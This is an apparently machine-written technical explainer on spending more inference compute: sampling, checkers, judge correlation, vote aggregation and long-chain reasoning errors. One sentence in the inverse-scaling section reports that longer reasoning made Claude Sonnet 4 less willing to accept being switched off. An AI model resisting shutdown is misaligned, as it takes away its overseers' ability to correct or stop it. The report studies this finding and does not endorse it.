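### Problems that sampling can't reach

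Dividing the attempts among several strategies doesn't help if none of the strategies can work. Brown and colleagues tested eight Pythia models on programming contest problems, and none of the models solved any problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each. On MATH, one of the smallest Pythia models solved 0.27% of the problems with one attempt at each and 57% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models saw too little code in training.

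In principle, a language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any program. But the chance of success shrinks exponentially with the program's length, as it does when guessing a long chain of reasoning steps, so no feasible number of attempts is enough for a long program. If the attempts are too short to hold the argument a problem needs, the chance is zero.

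### The price of the next solution

In one test at 2024 prices, each additional solved problem cost more as the number of attempts grew. Brown and colleagues ran an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, at $0.0072 per attempt. It solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each, 29.6% with five and 56% with 250. The first attempt at every issue cost about $2 in total, or under five cents per issue solved. The next four attempts per issue cost about 21 cents for each additional issue solved, and the 245 after that cost about $6.70. With a perfect checker, the user could stop working on each issue once it was solved, which would cut the $6.70 to between $3 and $5.

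Even so, five attempts from this model solved more issues than one attempt from GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for less than a third of the money.

Suppose a user drops problems once they are solved and keeps trying the rest. Under the power law, once each remaining problem has had a large number of attempts *k*, one more attempt at each solves a fraction *b*/*k* of them, so the next solution takes about *k*/*b* attempts. If *b* is ½, that is about 20,000 attempts when each remaining problem has had 10,000, and about two million when each has had a million.

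## What happens when the checker makes mistakes?

A checker can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. Its true-positive rate, *t*, is the share of right answers it accepts, and its false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Venktesh V and colleagues note that a simple rule may reject a right answer because it fails to recognise "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as the same. Wrong rejections waste attempts, but the user can make more. Wrong acceptances are harder to deal with, because more attempts also produce more of them.

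### The share of accepted answers that are right

Let *p* again be the chance that one attempt is right. An attempt is right and accepted with probability *p*·*t*, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − *p*)·*f*. So the share of accepted answers that are right is

*p*·*t* / (*p*·*t* + (1 − *p*)·*f*)

Suppose *p* is 0.1%, *t* is 90% and *f* is 1%. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 10 are right, and the checker accepts 9 of them. It also accepts about 100 of the 9,990 wrong ones, so only about 8% of the accepted answers are right. With a million attempts, the checker would accept about 900 right answers and 10,000 wrong ones, so the share that are right would still be about 8%.

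*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that submits one of its accepted answers at random. If *s* is the chance that the checker accepts an attempt (the denominator of the fraction above), the chance of success after *k* attempts is the share just calculated times 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. The table compares this result for the same example with the results for a checker that never accepts a wrong answer and for a pair of checkers with independent errors.

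| Attempts | *f* = 0 | *f* = 1% | Two independent checks, each with *f* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 8.6% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 59% | 8.3% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 8.3% | 89% |

At ten attempts, the checker's mistakes barely lower the chance of success. The paper proves that accepting wrong answers lowers this chance by at most *k*·*f*, so when the budget is small enough, the results nearly match the pass@*k* curve of a checker that never accepts a wrong answer. In this example, the first acceptance comes after 92 attempts on average, and attempts beyond the first few hundred add little.

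The odds that an accepted answer is right equal the odds before checking times *t*/*f*. In this example, checking raises the odds from 1:999 to about 1:11. If *p* were one in a million, *t*/*f* would have to be about a million for half of the accepted answers to be right. A problem with a *p* ten times smaller therefore needs ten times the *t*/*f* to keep accepted answers equally reliable, as well as ten times the attempts.

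With enough compute, one can use a much stricter checker. A checker that rejects more than half of the right answers (*t* = 45%) but accepts only one wrong answer in 10,000 raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 8% to 82%, and it needs only twice as many attempts. The ceiling also assumes that the system has to submit a single answer. If a person can read all 109 answers that the less strict checker accepted, that checker has still removed almost 99% of the reading.

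*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) derives the same ceiling in a different way. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another as efficiently as possible, to describe how selection shifts probability from a model's wrong answers to its right ones. A limit *β*, which the paper calls coverage, caps how far the selected answers may depart from the model's own distribution. Always delivering a right answer when *p* is 0.1% requires a *β* of at least 1/*p*, or 1,000.

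They measure the shortfall between the best result that *β* allows and the result with a flawed checker. As *β* rises from a low level, the shortfall grows, because the best possible result improves faster than the flawed checker can follow. Over a middle range, a good enough checker can shrink it. Once *β* exceeds both 1/*p* and 1/*s*, the shortfall stays constant at

(1 − *p*)(1 − *p*·*J*/*s*)

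where *J* = *t* − *f*, known as Youden's index, is zero for a checker that guesses at random. Substituting the definitions turns this into one minus the share of accepted answers that are right.

Tests with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 14 billion parameters followed the predicted curves. The smaller model needed about eight attempts per accepted answer with the flawed checker and about six with a perfect one, so roughly one in six of its answers was right. The experiments therefore confirm the formula for fairly easy problems, but the study did not test it on problems where one answer in a thousand or fewer is right.

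### Second opinions that share mistakes

A second check with the same error rates and independent mistakes raises the share of right answers in the example from 8% to 89%. It again removes 99% of the wrong answers but only 10% of the right ones. A third such check would bring the share to 99.9%. But if the second checker accepts every wrong answer the first accepted, the share stays at 8%.

Model judges, which are language models asked to grade answers, fall between these extremes. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as

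*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a correlation of 0.39 reduced nine judges to about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would predict fewer than one.

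The benefit of adding judges also saturates, because the formula approaches 1/*ρ* as *k* grows. A thousand judges with a correlation of 0.21 would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

A single checker's mistakes can also cluster by problem. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) studies a training method that scores a group of answers to each question, and suggests that a checker may misjudge a whole group together. Having more checkers vote on each answer would not fix that. The evidence is tentative because the paper can't separate this effect from differences in difficulty between questions. But if mistakes do cluster this way, an average *f* of 1% could mean that the checker catches every wrong answer on 99 problems out of 100 and none on the last. Extra attempts would be safe on the 99 but worthless on the last, and the user wouldn't know which problem that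 was.

### Answers that arrive late

An answer that passes the checker only after many failed attempts is more likely to be wrong than one that passes on the first try. Long runs of failures happen mostly on problems with a low *p*, where the checker accepts more wrong answers than right ones.

In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), human experts rechecked mathematical solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. They judged 28% of the solutions wrong when the model had needed two attempts to pass, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two model judges rechecked the same solutions and found far fewer errors. The better judge put the shares at 12%, 18% and 24%, about half the experts' figures.

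Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in code. They let models resample until a program passed the standard tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and then ran a much larger hidden set of tests. Most tasks were easy for the model and took a few attempts. Programs that passed the standard tests on the harder tasks were more often wrong.

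They also assigned a penalty to wrong programs. When the penalty for a bug was four times the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even with free compute. For some models, the share of wrong programs rose much more slowly, which raised the best number of attempts when the penalty was small. The models date from 2024 and earlier, but regardless of model age, a weak model can't catch up with a strong one by resampling with the same checker if the strong model's first attempt is right more often than the weak model's accepted answers.

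### Picking the highest score

Under best-of-n, which submits the highest-scoring answer, drawing more samples can make the result worse.

Suppose 1% of a model's answers are right. Another 0.01% are wrong, but the checker scores them higher than any right answer. The rest are wrong and score low. With 100 samples, the top-scored answer is right 63% of the time, and with 1,000 samples it is right 90% of the time. With 10,000 samples, at least one of the misleading answers usually turns up, so the top-scored answer is right only 37% of the time. With 100,000 samples, it is practically never right.

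Drawing more samples can make the final answer worse only if the highest-scoring answers are less likely to be right than those with slightly lower scores. Users rarely know whether this is true of their checker, because the highest scores are rare and a small test won't contain enough of them.

In practice, accuracy often just flattens as samples are added. Brown and colleagues compared three ways of choosing among samples on mathematics problems: taking the answer that a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) scored highest, taking a majority vote, and taking a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. All three stopped improving at around 100 samples, while the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples kept rising past 95%.

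A better scorer raises that plateau. Most scorers evaluate one answer at a time. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network that scores each answer in view of all the others. Its inputs are the language model's internal representation of every final answer and the share of samples that agree with each one. On AMC12, an American school mathematics competition, choosing among 64 samples this way gave the right answer 58.7% of the time. The best alternative, a much larger scorer that evaluates answers separately, reached 55.2%.

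The network's confidence also predicted more accurately whether an answer was right. On AIME problems, its average squared error was about half that of a simple scorer that saw one answer at a time. A reliable confidence estimate lets a system stop all its branches once one answer looks good enough. On MATH problems, stopping this way matched the best accuracy of the one-at-a-time scorers with less than half the tokens.

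The gain in accuracy was modest and became consistent only with about 16 or more samples. The experiments used small language models and mathematics problems with short final answers, which a program can compare to see whether they match. Choosing among 64 long proofs would be a harder test.

### Checking proofs step by step

A proof can reach a true conclusion by a faulty argument, so a checker has to examine every step. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for step-by-step checking, built from 80 recent problems in ten mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and mathematicians graded all 1,860 steps in 200 of them. They marked a step wrong if it rested on an earlier wrong step or used a theorem without showing that its conditions held.

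The mathematicians marked 58% of the steps correct, but the published rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were fully correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half its steps right but produced only four fully correct solutions out of 72.

Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 models as verifiers, five of which are shown in the table. A solution counts as accepted if the verifier marked every step correct. The last two columns apply the formula above, first to the benchmark and then to an imaginary problem on which one solution in 1,000 is right.

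| Verifier | Right solutions accepted (*t*) | Wrong solutions accepted (*f*) | Accepted solutions that are right | The same if *p* were 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 6% | 78% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 9% | 69% | 0.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 88% | 20% | 54% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 41% | 39% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 84% | 24% | 0.1% |

The weaker verifiers marked nearly every step correct. GPT-5 was a useful grader on this benchmark, where about a fifth of the solutions were right, but the same error rates would make it nearly useless for finding one right proof among a thousand. The last column is probably somewhat optimistic, since the stronger models' mistakes were harder for the verifiers to catch than Claude Sonnet 4's. But these are 2025 models, and current ones may have lower error rates.

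Pandit and colleagues also gave the verifiers more compute. They scored verifiers on single steps with the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps caught. Raising gpt-oss-120B from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting increased this score from 61 to 75. The score for gpt-oss-20B rose from 60 to 71, and GPT-5 improved by about 12% relative to its score at the low setting.

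For gpt-oss-20B, they also collected 32 verdicts at the low setting and took majority votes over samples of 4 to 16. The votes did barely better than a single verdict. They attribute this to proof checking being a serial task, because each step depends on the ones before it. Shared errors would produce the same result, since a judge that misses a gap at the low setting will probably miss it again. They tested voting on only this one small model, so a stronger model might gain more.

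More encouragingly, checking was easier than solving, at least for the problems in this study. When the three models that wrote the solutions graded their own work, they usually judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at spotting mistakes in its own solutions, which is a reason not to use the same model to write the branches and judge them.

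### Which checkers to trust

Formal proof checkers are the most reliable kind. A mathematician or a model writes the proof in a strict formal language, and a program checks every inference. Stroebl and colleagues treat such checkers as free of false positives, so wrong proofs are never accepted, however many attempts are made. But the problem can still be mistranslated into the formal language, and a valid proof of a mistranslated statement doesn't solve the original problem.

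A computer rarely makes mistakes when it measures an objective, such as a program's running time or the length of a delivery route, but the measurement may not match what the user wants. For example, a program may be fast on the inputs in the timing test and slow on all others, and a large search will tend to find such programs if they exist.

Test suites check only the cases someone thought to include. Stroebl and colleagues looked through programs that had passed HumanEval's standard tests but failed the larger set. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. The standard tests contained only whole numbers, so it passed. Another program failed on an empty list, and a third was too slow on large inputs.

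Human experts can judge almost any kind of answer, including proofs in ordinary language, and the studies above use their judgments as the standard for other checkers. But experts also make mistakes. *Hard2Verify* put every solution through an initial grading and three rounds of review. The initial grading took 90 minutes on average. At that rate, grading 10,000 solutions once would take about 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work for one person.

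Model judges are much faster but the least reliable on proofs. Pandit and colleagues describe a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. Human graders caught the gap, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, did not mention it and accepted the step. Seed-OSS-36B also accepted a proof by cases that left out a case.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested existing model judges across a range of frontier models on expert-marked solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They write that models have become much better at solving competition problems, but that there is much less research on how well they check proofs written in ordinary language, and that experts still do most of this checking. They also built a system that produces convincing flawed proofs through repeated self-criticism.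 Developers can use it to look for errors a judge misses before they rely on that judge in a large search.

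## How are many lines of reasoning merged into one answer?

Aggregation turns the results of many branches into one answer. It can select a single branch, as a checker does when it scores answers one at a time, or combine the branches' results. Some methods use only each branch's final answer, and others use the reasoning behind it.

### Majority voting

Majority voting needs no checker, because it only counts final answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time, one wrong answer 35% of the time and another 25% of the time. With enough votes, the tally settles close to these percentages and the right answer wins. If the first two percentages are swapped, the first wrong answer wins just as reliably. The table shows the chance that voting returns the right answer.

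| Votes | Right answer 40%, leading mistake 35% | Right answer 35%, leading mistake 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% |
| 100 | 71% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 3% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | practically 0 |

*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) proves that, with unlimited votes, accuracy on a problem is 1 if the right answer is the model's most common one and 0 otherwise. On a yes-or-no question, the right answer therefore needs more than half the votes. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) analyses this case. With many possible answers, the right one can win with a much smaller share. For example, 10% of the votes is enough if the other 90% are split evenly among 90 different wrong answers.

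The number of votes needed depends on *γ*, the gap between the shares of the two most common answers. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that *K* votes return the most common of *m* answers with probability at least

1 − (*m* − 1)e^(−*Kγ*²/2)

For the three-answer problem, where *γ* is 5%, this guarantee reaches 99% at about 4,200 votes, while a direct calculation gives about 1,600. Both numbers grow with 1/*γ*², so a gap of one percentage point takes 25 times as many votes as a gap of five.

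*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) estimated how accurate 11 open models would be with unlimited votes, using at least 80 answers to each problem. On the 30 AIME problems from 2025, GPT-OSS-20B was right 74% of the time with one answer and would reach 90%, or 27 problems, with unlimited votes. More votes can't help with the other three. On the GPQA science questions, its limit was 72%, up from 64% with one answer. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking gained only about one percentage point on those questions.

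Voting doesn't need the same number of answers for every problem. Komiyama and colleagues stopped sampling once the leading answer was statistically unlikely to be overtaken. On MATH problems, an average of three answers did as well as a fixed ten, and an average of about ten did as well as a fixed 100.

Mixing models can raise the limit. Suppose a second model also gives the right answer 35% of the time, but its most common wrong answer, at 40%, is a different one. Voting fails with either model alone. If each model supplies half the votes, the right answer keeps its 35% while each of those wrong answers falls to 20%, so the right answer wins. In the team's tests, adding a model with a limit of 73% on AIME 2025 to GPT-OSS-20B raised the limit from 90% to 93%, or one more problem. The gain depends on how much weight each model gets. When the team fitted weights to the 2024 problems and applied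 them to 2025, the mixture did worse than its best member in about a third of 165 combinations.

### Weighting the votes

A weighted vote counts some answers more than others, usually based on a scorer's rating or the model's stated confidence. The right answer wins if its share of the votes times its average weight is higher than the same product for every wrong answer. If the most common wrong answer gets 40% of the votes, the right answer needs about 1.14 times its average weight to match it with 35% of the votes, and 40 times with 1%. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that a weighted vote can keep failing no matter how many samples it gets, even when the scores are accurate.

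*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Lee, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested majority votes and votes weighted by stated confidence on agents that searched the web, with eight branches per problem. On 150 questions from BrowseComp, which take a lot of browsing to answer, the open model GLM-4.7-Flash was right 27% of the time with one branch, 33% with a majority vote and 51% with a weighted vote. On 155 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it was right 25% of the time with one branch, 26% with a majority vote and 28% with a weighted vote, although at least one of the eight branches was right on 51% of the questions.

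### Writing a new answer

In learned synthesis, a trained model reads the branches' answers and writes its own. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a small model called the sample set aggregator to do this. A separate model with 7 billion parameters, which they left unchanged, wrote five solutions to each mathematics problem. The aggregator, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, read the problem and all five solutions and gave a final answer. They trained the aggregator by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.05 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise.

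On average across five mathematics tests, a single solution was right 45.5% of the time, and a majority vote of five was right 49.7% of the time. Using a scorer with 7 billion parameters to choose among the five raised accuracy to 53.0%, and the largest aggregator reached 56.1%. At least one of the five solutions was right 59.7% of the time, which is the accuracy a perfect checker would reach by choosing among them, so the aggregator closed almost two-thirds of the gap between voting and a perfect checker. Training was essential, because an ordinary Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 43.8% when prompted to merge the same solutions, which is worse than a single solution.

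The aggregator mostly learned to choose one of the answers it was given. On MATH it was right on 79% of problems, and in 76% it had copied one of the five answers. Most of the rest were cases where the grading program could not read a solution's answer because of its format. The aggregator's accuracy also fell when it had to read 20 solutions.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PaCoRe*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to merge its own branches over several rounds. In the largest setting, 32 branches attempt the problem separately, and the system keeps only their final conclusions. Four new branches each read the problem and all 32 conclusions and reason again. A last branch then reads their four conclusions and writes the answer. The team used reinforcement learning to reward right answers and removed training problems on which too many of the incoming conclusions were right, so that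 copying the majority would not be enough.

On the 2025 problems of HMMT, a mathematics tournament run by Harvard and MIT students, the starting model scored 75% with one chain. A vote among 16 chains scored 86%, and a vote among 256 scored 85% using 12.4 million tokens. *PaCoRe* reached 94.5% with 1.8 million. Some of the gap between voting and *PaCoRe* may come from *PaCoRe*'s extra training, which the voting model did not have. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored 93.2% with about 16,000 tokens, so *PaCoRe*'s small model used over 100 times as many tokens to match it.

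Before training, the model tended to ignore the other branches' conclusions on programming problems and start from scratch. During training, it became more likely to find the right answer when every conclusion it had read was wrong, which voting on those conclusions cannot do. The conclusions used in training came from the fixed starting model, so the model practised reading other branches' conclusions but not writing ones that would help other branches.

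### Splitting and rejoining one line of reasoning

The methods above merge complete attempts. In fork-and-join reasoning, a model instead learns to split its work partway through and then rejoin it. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) describes two actions the model can take while it writes. "Spawn" starts several threads that can't read one another. "Join" concatenates or summarises their results, and the original line of reasoning continues from there.

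*Parason* (2026) distinguishes forks that divide a problem into subtasks from forks that try the same problem in several ways, and trains models on both. It measures time by the number of tokens on the longest path. If a model writes 2,000 tokens, forks into branches of 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000, and writes another 1,000 after the join, it produces 12,000 tokens, but the longest path is 8,000. Because the join has to wait for the longest branch, the three branches give a speed-up of only 1.5.

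*Native Parallel Reasoner* (2025) trains this skill in three stages. Reinforcement learning first gets the model to use the forking format without outside examples. Training on the model's own outputs then makes the format stable, and a final round of reinforcement learning improves the parallel reasoning.

Less is public about how commercial products merge lines of reasoning. Hu and colleagues write that systems from xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reportedly use massive parallel compute, but that the companies haven't disclosed the technical details. Epoch AI's description of Grok 4 Heavy also doesn't specify how the system merges its instances' results. Without these details, outsiders can't compare the products' merging methods with the published ones.

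### Too much to read

A merging model is limited by its context window. If 100 branches write 50,000 tokens each, they produce 5 million tokens. A 128,000-token window could hold at most 1,280 tokens from each branch, or about one in 40, with no room left to reason. A million-token window would hold only a fifth of the material.

Lee and colleagues compared three ways around this. The merging model can read only the final answers, read a summary of each branch, or start from the final answers and look up passages as needed, using tools that search a branch by keyword or read a chosen range of steps. The table gives results for GLM-4.7-Flash merging eight of its own branches. ResearchRubrics is a set of open-ended research tasks, with answers graded by a model judge against detailed criteria.

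| What the merging model reads | BrowseComp | Humanity's Last Exam | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a single branch) | 27.4 | 25.0 | 37.5 |
| Final answers | 53.3 | 32.9 | 36.8 |
| Summaries | 55.3 | 34.8 | 31.7 |
| Final answers and passages it looks up | 56.0 | 37.4 | 45.3 |

On BrowseComp, the last two methods differ by a single question. On the research reports, merging from summaries gave worse results than not merging, which Lee and colleagues attribute to lost detail. Writing the summaries also added 41% to the cost of the eight branches, while looking up passages added 5.7%. But a reader that looks up passages is still limited to one context window, so it could examine only a small part of 100 branches. The tests used at most eight.

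### Merging in a tree

A model can merge larger numbers of branches in stages. Suppose each branch ends by writing a 10,000-token summary, and a merging model reads ten summaries at a time and writes a new one of the same length. With one hundred branches, ten merges produce ten summaries and one more merge combines those, for a total of 11 merges over two levels. Each additional level allows ten times as many branches.

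The tree adds little time as the number of branches grows. At 50 tokens a second, a 50,000-token branch takes 1,000 seconds and each round of summaries takes 200. The whole job takes 1,600 seconds with 100 branches and 2,000 seconds with 10,000 branches.

Lost information is a bigger problem, because every summary may leave out something important. If each summary keeps a given finding with probability *r*, the finding survives the first summary and *d* levels of merging with probability *r*^(*d* + 1).

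| Branches | Levels | Merges | Finding survives if *r* = 90% | Finding survives if *r* = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 11 | 73% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1,111 | 59% | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 111,111 | 48% | 93% |

Combining two findings is harder. If they come from distant branches, they meet only at the last merge, and both have to reach it. With 10,000 branches and *r* at 90%, both do so 43% of the time. A finding has more chances to get through if many branches made it, but on a hard problem the decisive step may be one that only a single branch found.

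Nobody has a reliable general figure for *r*. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports 89% accuracy with fixed-size summaries that can be merged, against 93% with exact totals, but it summarised data records, which are much easier to condense than reasoning. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026), which studies agents that divide work among helpers, points out that losses depend on how the rule for cutting text interacts with the shape of the data. For example, a rule that always drops the end of a long result won't lose information at random, but will lose whatever tends to come last, in every branch at once.

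### Wider or deeper

A system with a fixed compute budget can run more branches (width) or longer ones (depth), and it can choose between them as it works. *LLMs Improving LLMs* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a control problem, in which a program can at each step open a branch, extend one by 500 tokens, check the answer a branch would give if it stopped now, drop a branch, or finish. A 64-way vote is the special case in which the program opens 64 branches and runs them all to the end.

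The team had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write the control program. They recorded 128 chains for each problem in advance, so candidate programs could replay them in testing without running the model. Claude Code revised its program over five rounds, using logs of where earlier versions had wasted compute. The search took 160 minutes and cost about $40.

The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms* describes the resulting program, AutoTTS, which tracks how agreement among the branches changes over several rounds. It opens more branches if agreement barely changes, but not if agreement rises quickly. It gives extra compute to branches that match the current majority and drops a branch only after it has differed from the majority for several rounds.

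In its low-token setting, AutoTTS used about 70% fewer tokens than a 64-way vote and had an average accuracy of 45.3%, compared with 45.2% for the vote. The table shows each model's accuracy, averaged over two mathematics competitions that the search had not used, with tokens per problem in brackets. The middle column shows an older rule that draws one answer at a time and stops once enough agree.

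| Model | 64-way vote | Stop on agreement | AutoTTS, economical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 23.2% (914,000) | 23.2% (617,000) | 21.8% (254,000) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.3% (1,094,000) | 34.3% (594,000) | 38.6% (344,000) |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.1% (1,128,000) | 60.2% (333,000) | 59.8% (349,000) |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.8% (1,196,000) | 62.8% (486,000) | 61.1% (379,000) |

AutoTTS was slightly less accurate than the vote on three of the four models, but a large gain on the fourth made the averages about equal. On Qwen3-4B the older rule did as well with slightly fewer tokens, though it takes longer because it draws answers one after another. With a larger compute budget, AutoTTS raised accuracy on Qwen3-1.7B to 40.6% but stayed within half a point of the vote on the two largest models. Much of the compute in a 64-way vote is therefore wasted, but cutting that waste clearly raised the best accuracy for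 only one model. A program that favours the current majority will also tend to reinforce a mistake that many lines of reasoning share.

Token counts also don't measure waiting time, which depends on the longest branch. *From Pareto to Preference* (2026) builds on AutoTTS by letting each user set targets for accuracy, delay and cost together.

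## Does a model keep improving as it reasons for longer?

A longer chain of reasoning is worth its cost only if it is more likely to end in the right answer. On hard problems it often is, at least at first. OpenAI's 2024 chart for o1 showed accuracy rising smoothly along a logarithmic compute axis. If the rise is a straight line on such an axis and *T* is the number of reasoning tokens, then

accuracy = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *T*

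Every tenfold increase in tokens adds *b* percentage points of accuracy. If *b* is 10, a model that scores 60% with 10,000 tokens per problem scores 70% with 100,000 and 80% with a million. The gains have to shrink eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

A straight line describes a whole set of problems, and a single problem can behave differently. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model solves each problem once its reasoning passes some minimum length, and never before. The score at *T* tokens is then the share of problems whose minimum is below *T*. Plotted against tokens on a logarithmic scale, it rises in a straight line if as many problems need between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens as need between 10,000 and 100,000. But for any one problem, the chance of success jumps from zero to one at its minimum length, which nobody knows in advance.

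*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* measured how much work a model can do in one reply when the task needs no insight. The model gets a dictionary that pairs words with numbers and has to add up the numbers for a list of words. Its score was the longest list it could handle with 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four words when it had to answer immediately, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100. Other 2025 reasoning models scored higher, with 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. A sum can be split into independent parts, so this task tests accuracy over many steps more than the ability to follow a long chain of dependent steps.

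### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Performance sometimes falls as a model reasons for longer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found no such losses on standard arithmetic tests, so they wrote tasks meant to cause them. They varied reasoning length in two ways. In one, they asked the models to use a set token budget. In the other, they let the models choose the length, drew five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

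One task was a trivial question surrounded by distractions. The prompt might mention an apple and an orange, add irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and ask how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the distractions were mathematical and to about 80% when they were code. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five mathematical distractions, but only when the model chose how long to reason. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and with code distractions its accuracy improved as its reasoning budget grew.

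In the transcripts, models found the simple answer partway through, then went back to the distractions and answered incorrectly. When a trivial question was worded like a famous puzzle, such as the birthday paradox, o3 instead tended to apply the puzzle's complicated solution. It did better when extra distractions made the puzzle harder to recognise.

The other tasks were less artificial. When the models predicted students' grades from their habits, longer reasoning led several of them to rely less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing them a few students with known grades largely fixed this. On logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, when the models chose how long to reason, every one did worse in its longer answers. In those answers, the models often tried every possible arrangement and second-guessed deductions they had already made. When the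 reasoning budget was set for them, the results were mixed.

Gema and colleagues also list a fifth kind of failure, in behaviour rather than accuracy. On questions about being switched off, the share of answers that accepted it fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 with longer reasoning, but rose from 72% to 76% for o3.

Ranking answers by length can't fully separate cause from effect, because a model that is already confused may write more. Setting the reasoning budget in advance is a cleaner test, and Claude Opus 4 lost accuracy on the counting questions with both methods. The losses are therefore real, but the tasks were chosen to produce them, so the results are weak evidence of how common such losses are in ordinary use.

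All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the study doesn't show whether 2026 models have the same weaknesses. Training can remove some of them. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) found that an untrained audio model's performance collapsed as its reasoning got longer, and that ordinary reinforcement learning gave erratic results. After training that also rewarded the reasoning process, accuracy rose to 77.1%. That accuracy peaked at 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, so the result is not evidence about chains of a million tokens.

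### Small errors over many steps

Even a model that never gets distracted occasionally makes mistakes. Suppose it gets each step right with probability *q*, never corrects a mistake, and fails the task if it makes one. Then it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *q*ⁿ, which falls to one half when *n* = ln ½ / ln *q*.

| Success per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | Steps at which success is 50% |
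|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | under 0.01% | practically 0 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 6,931 |

Cutting the per-step error rate tenfold lets a model complete tasks about ten times longer. Raising per-step accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it raises the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error from 37% to 90%.

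In practice, the per-step accuracy *q* can fall as the work goes on. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* also gave models the adding task one word at a time, with no room to reason. Qwen3-32B got the first step right almost every time, yet within 15 turns it was more likely than not to have made a mistake. With a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would not have reached that point until turn 69.

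To find out why, the study edited the record of earlier answers. Even when the record was perfect, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 because the context was longer, though very large models mostly avoided this loss. When the record contained wrong totals, accuracy fell further, and this extra drop was no smaller for larger models. Seeing their own mistakes had made the models more likely to make new ones, and telling them to check their work didn't fully solve this. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because they worked out each turn without looking back at their earlier totals.

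### Does an agent have a half-life?

The same reasoning can apply to agents whose tasks don't come in countable steps. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had people complete a set of mostly software tasks and used the time they took as each task's length. It then recorded how often AI agents succeeded at each length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing, or hazard, for every minute of human work a task contains. If *h* is the length at which it succeeds half the time, then

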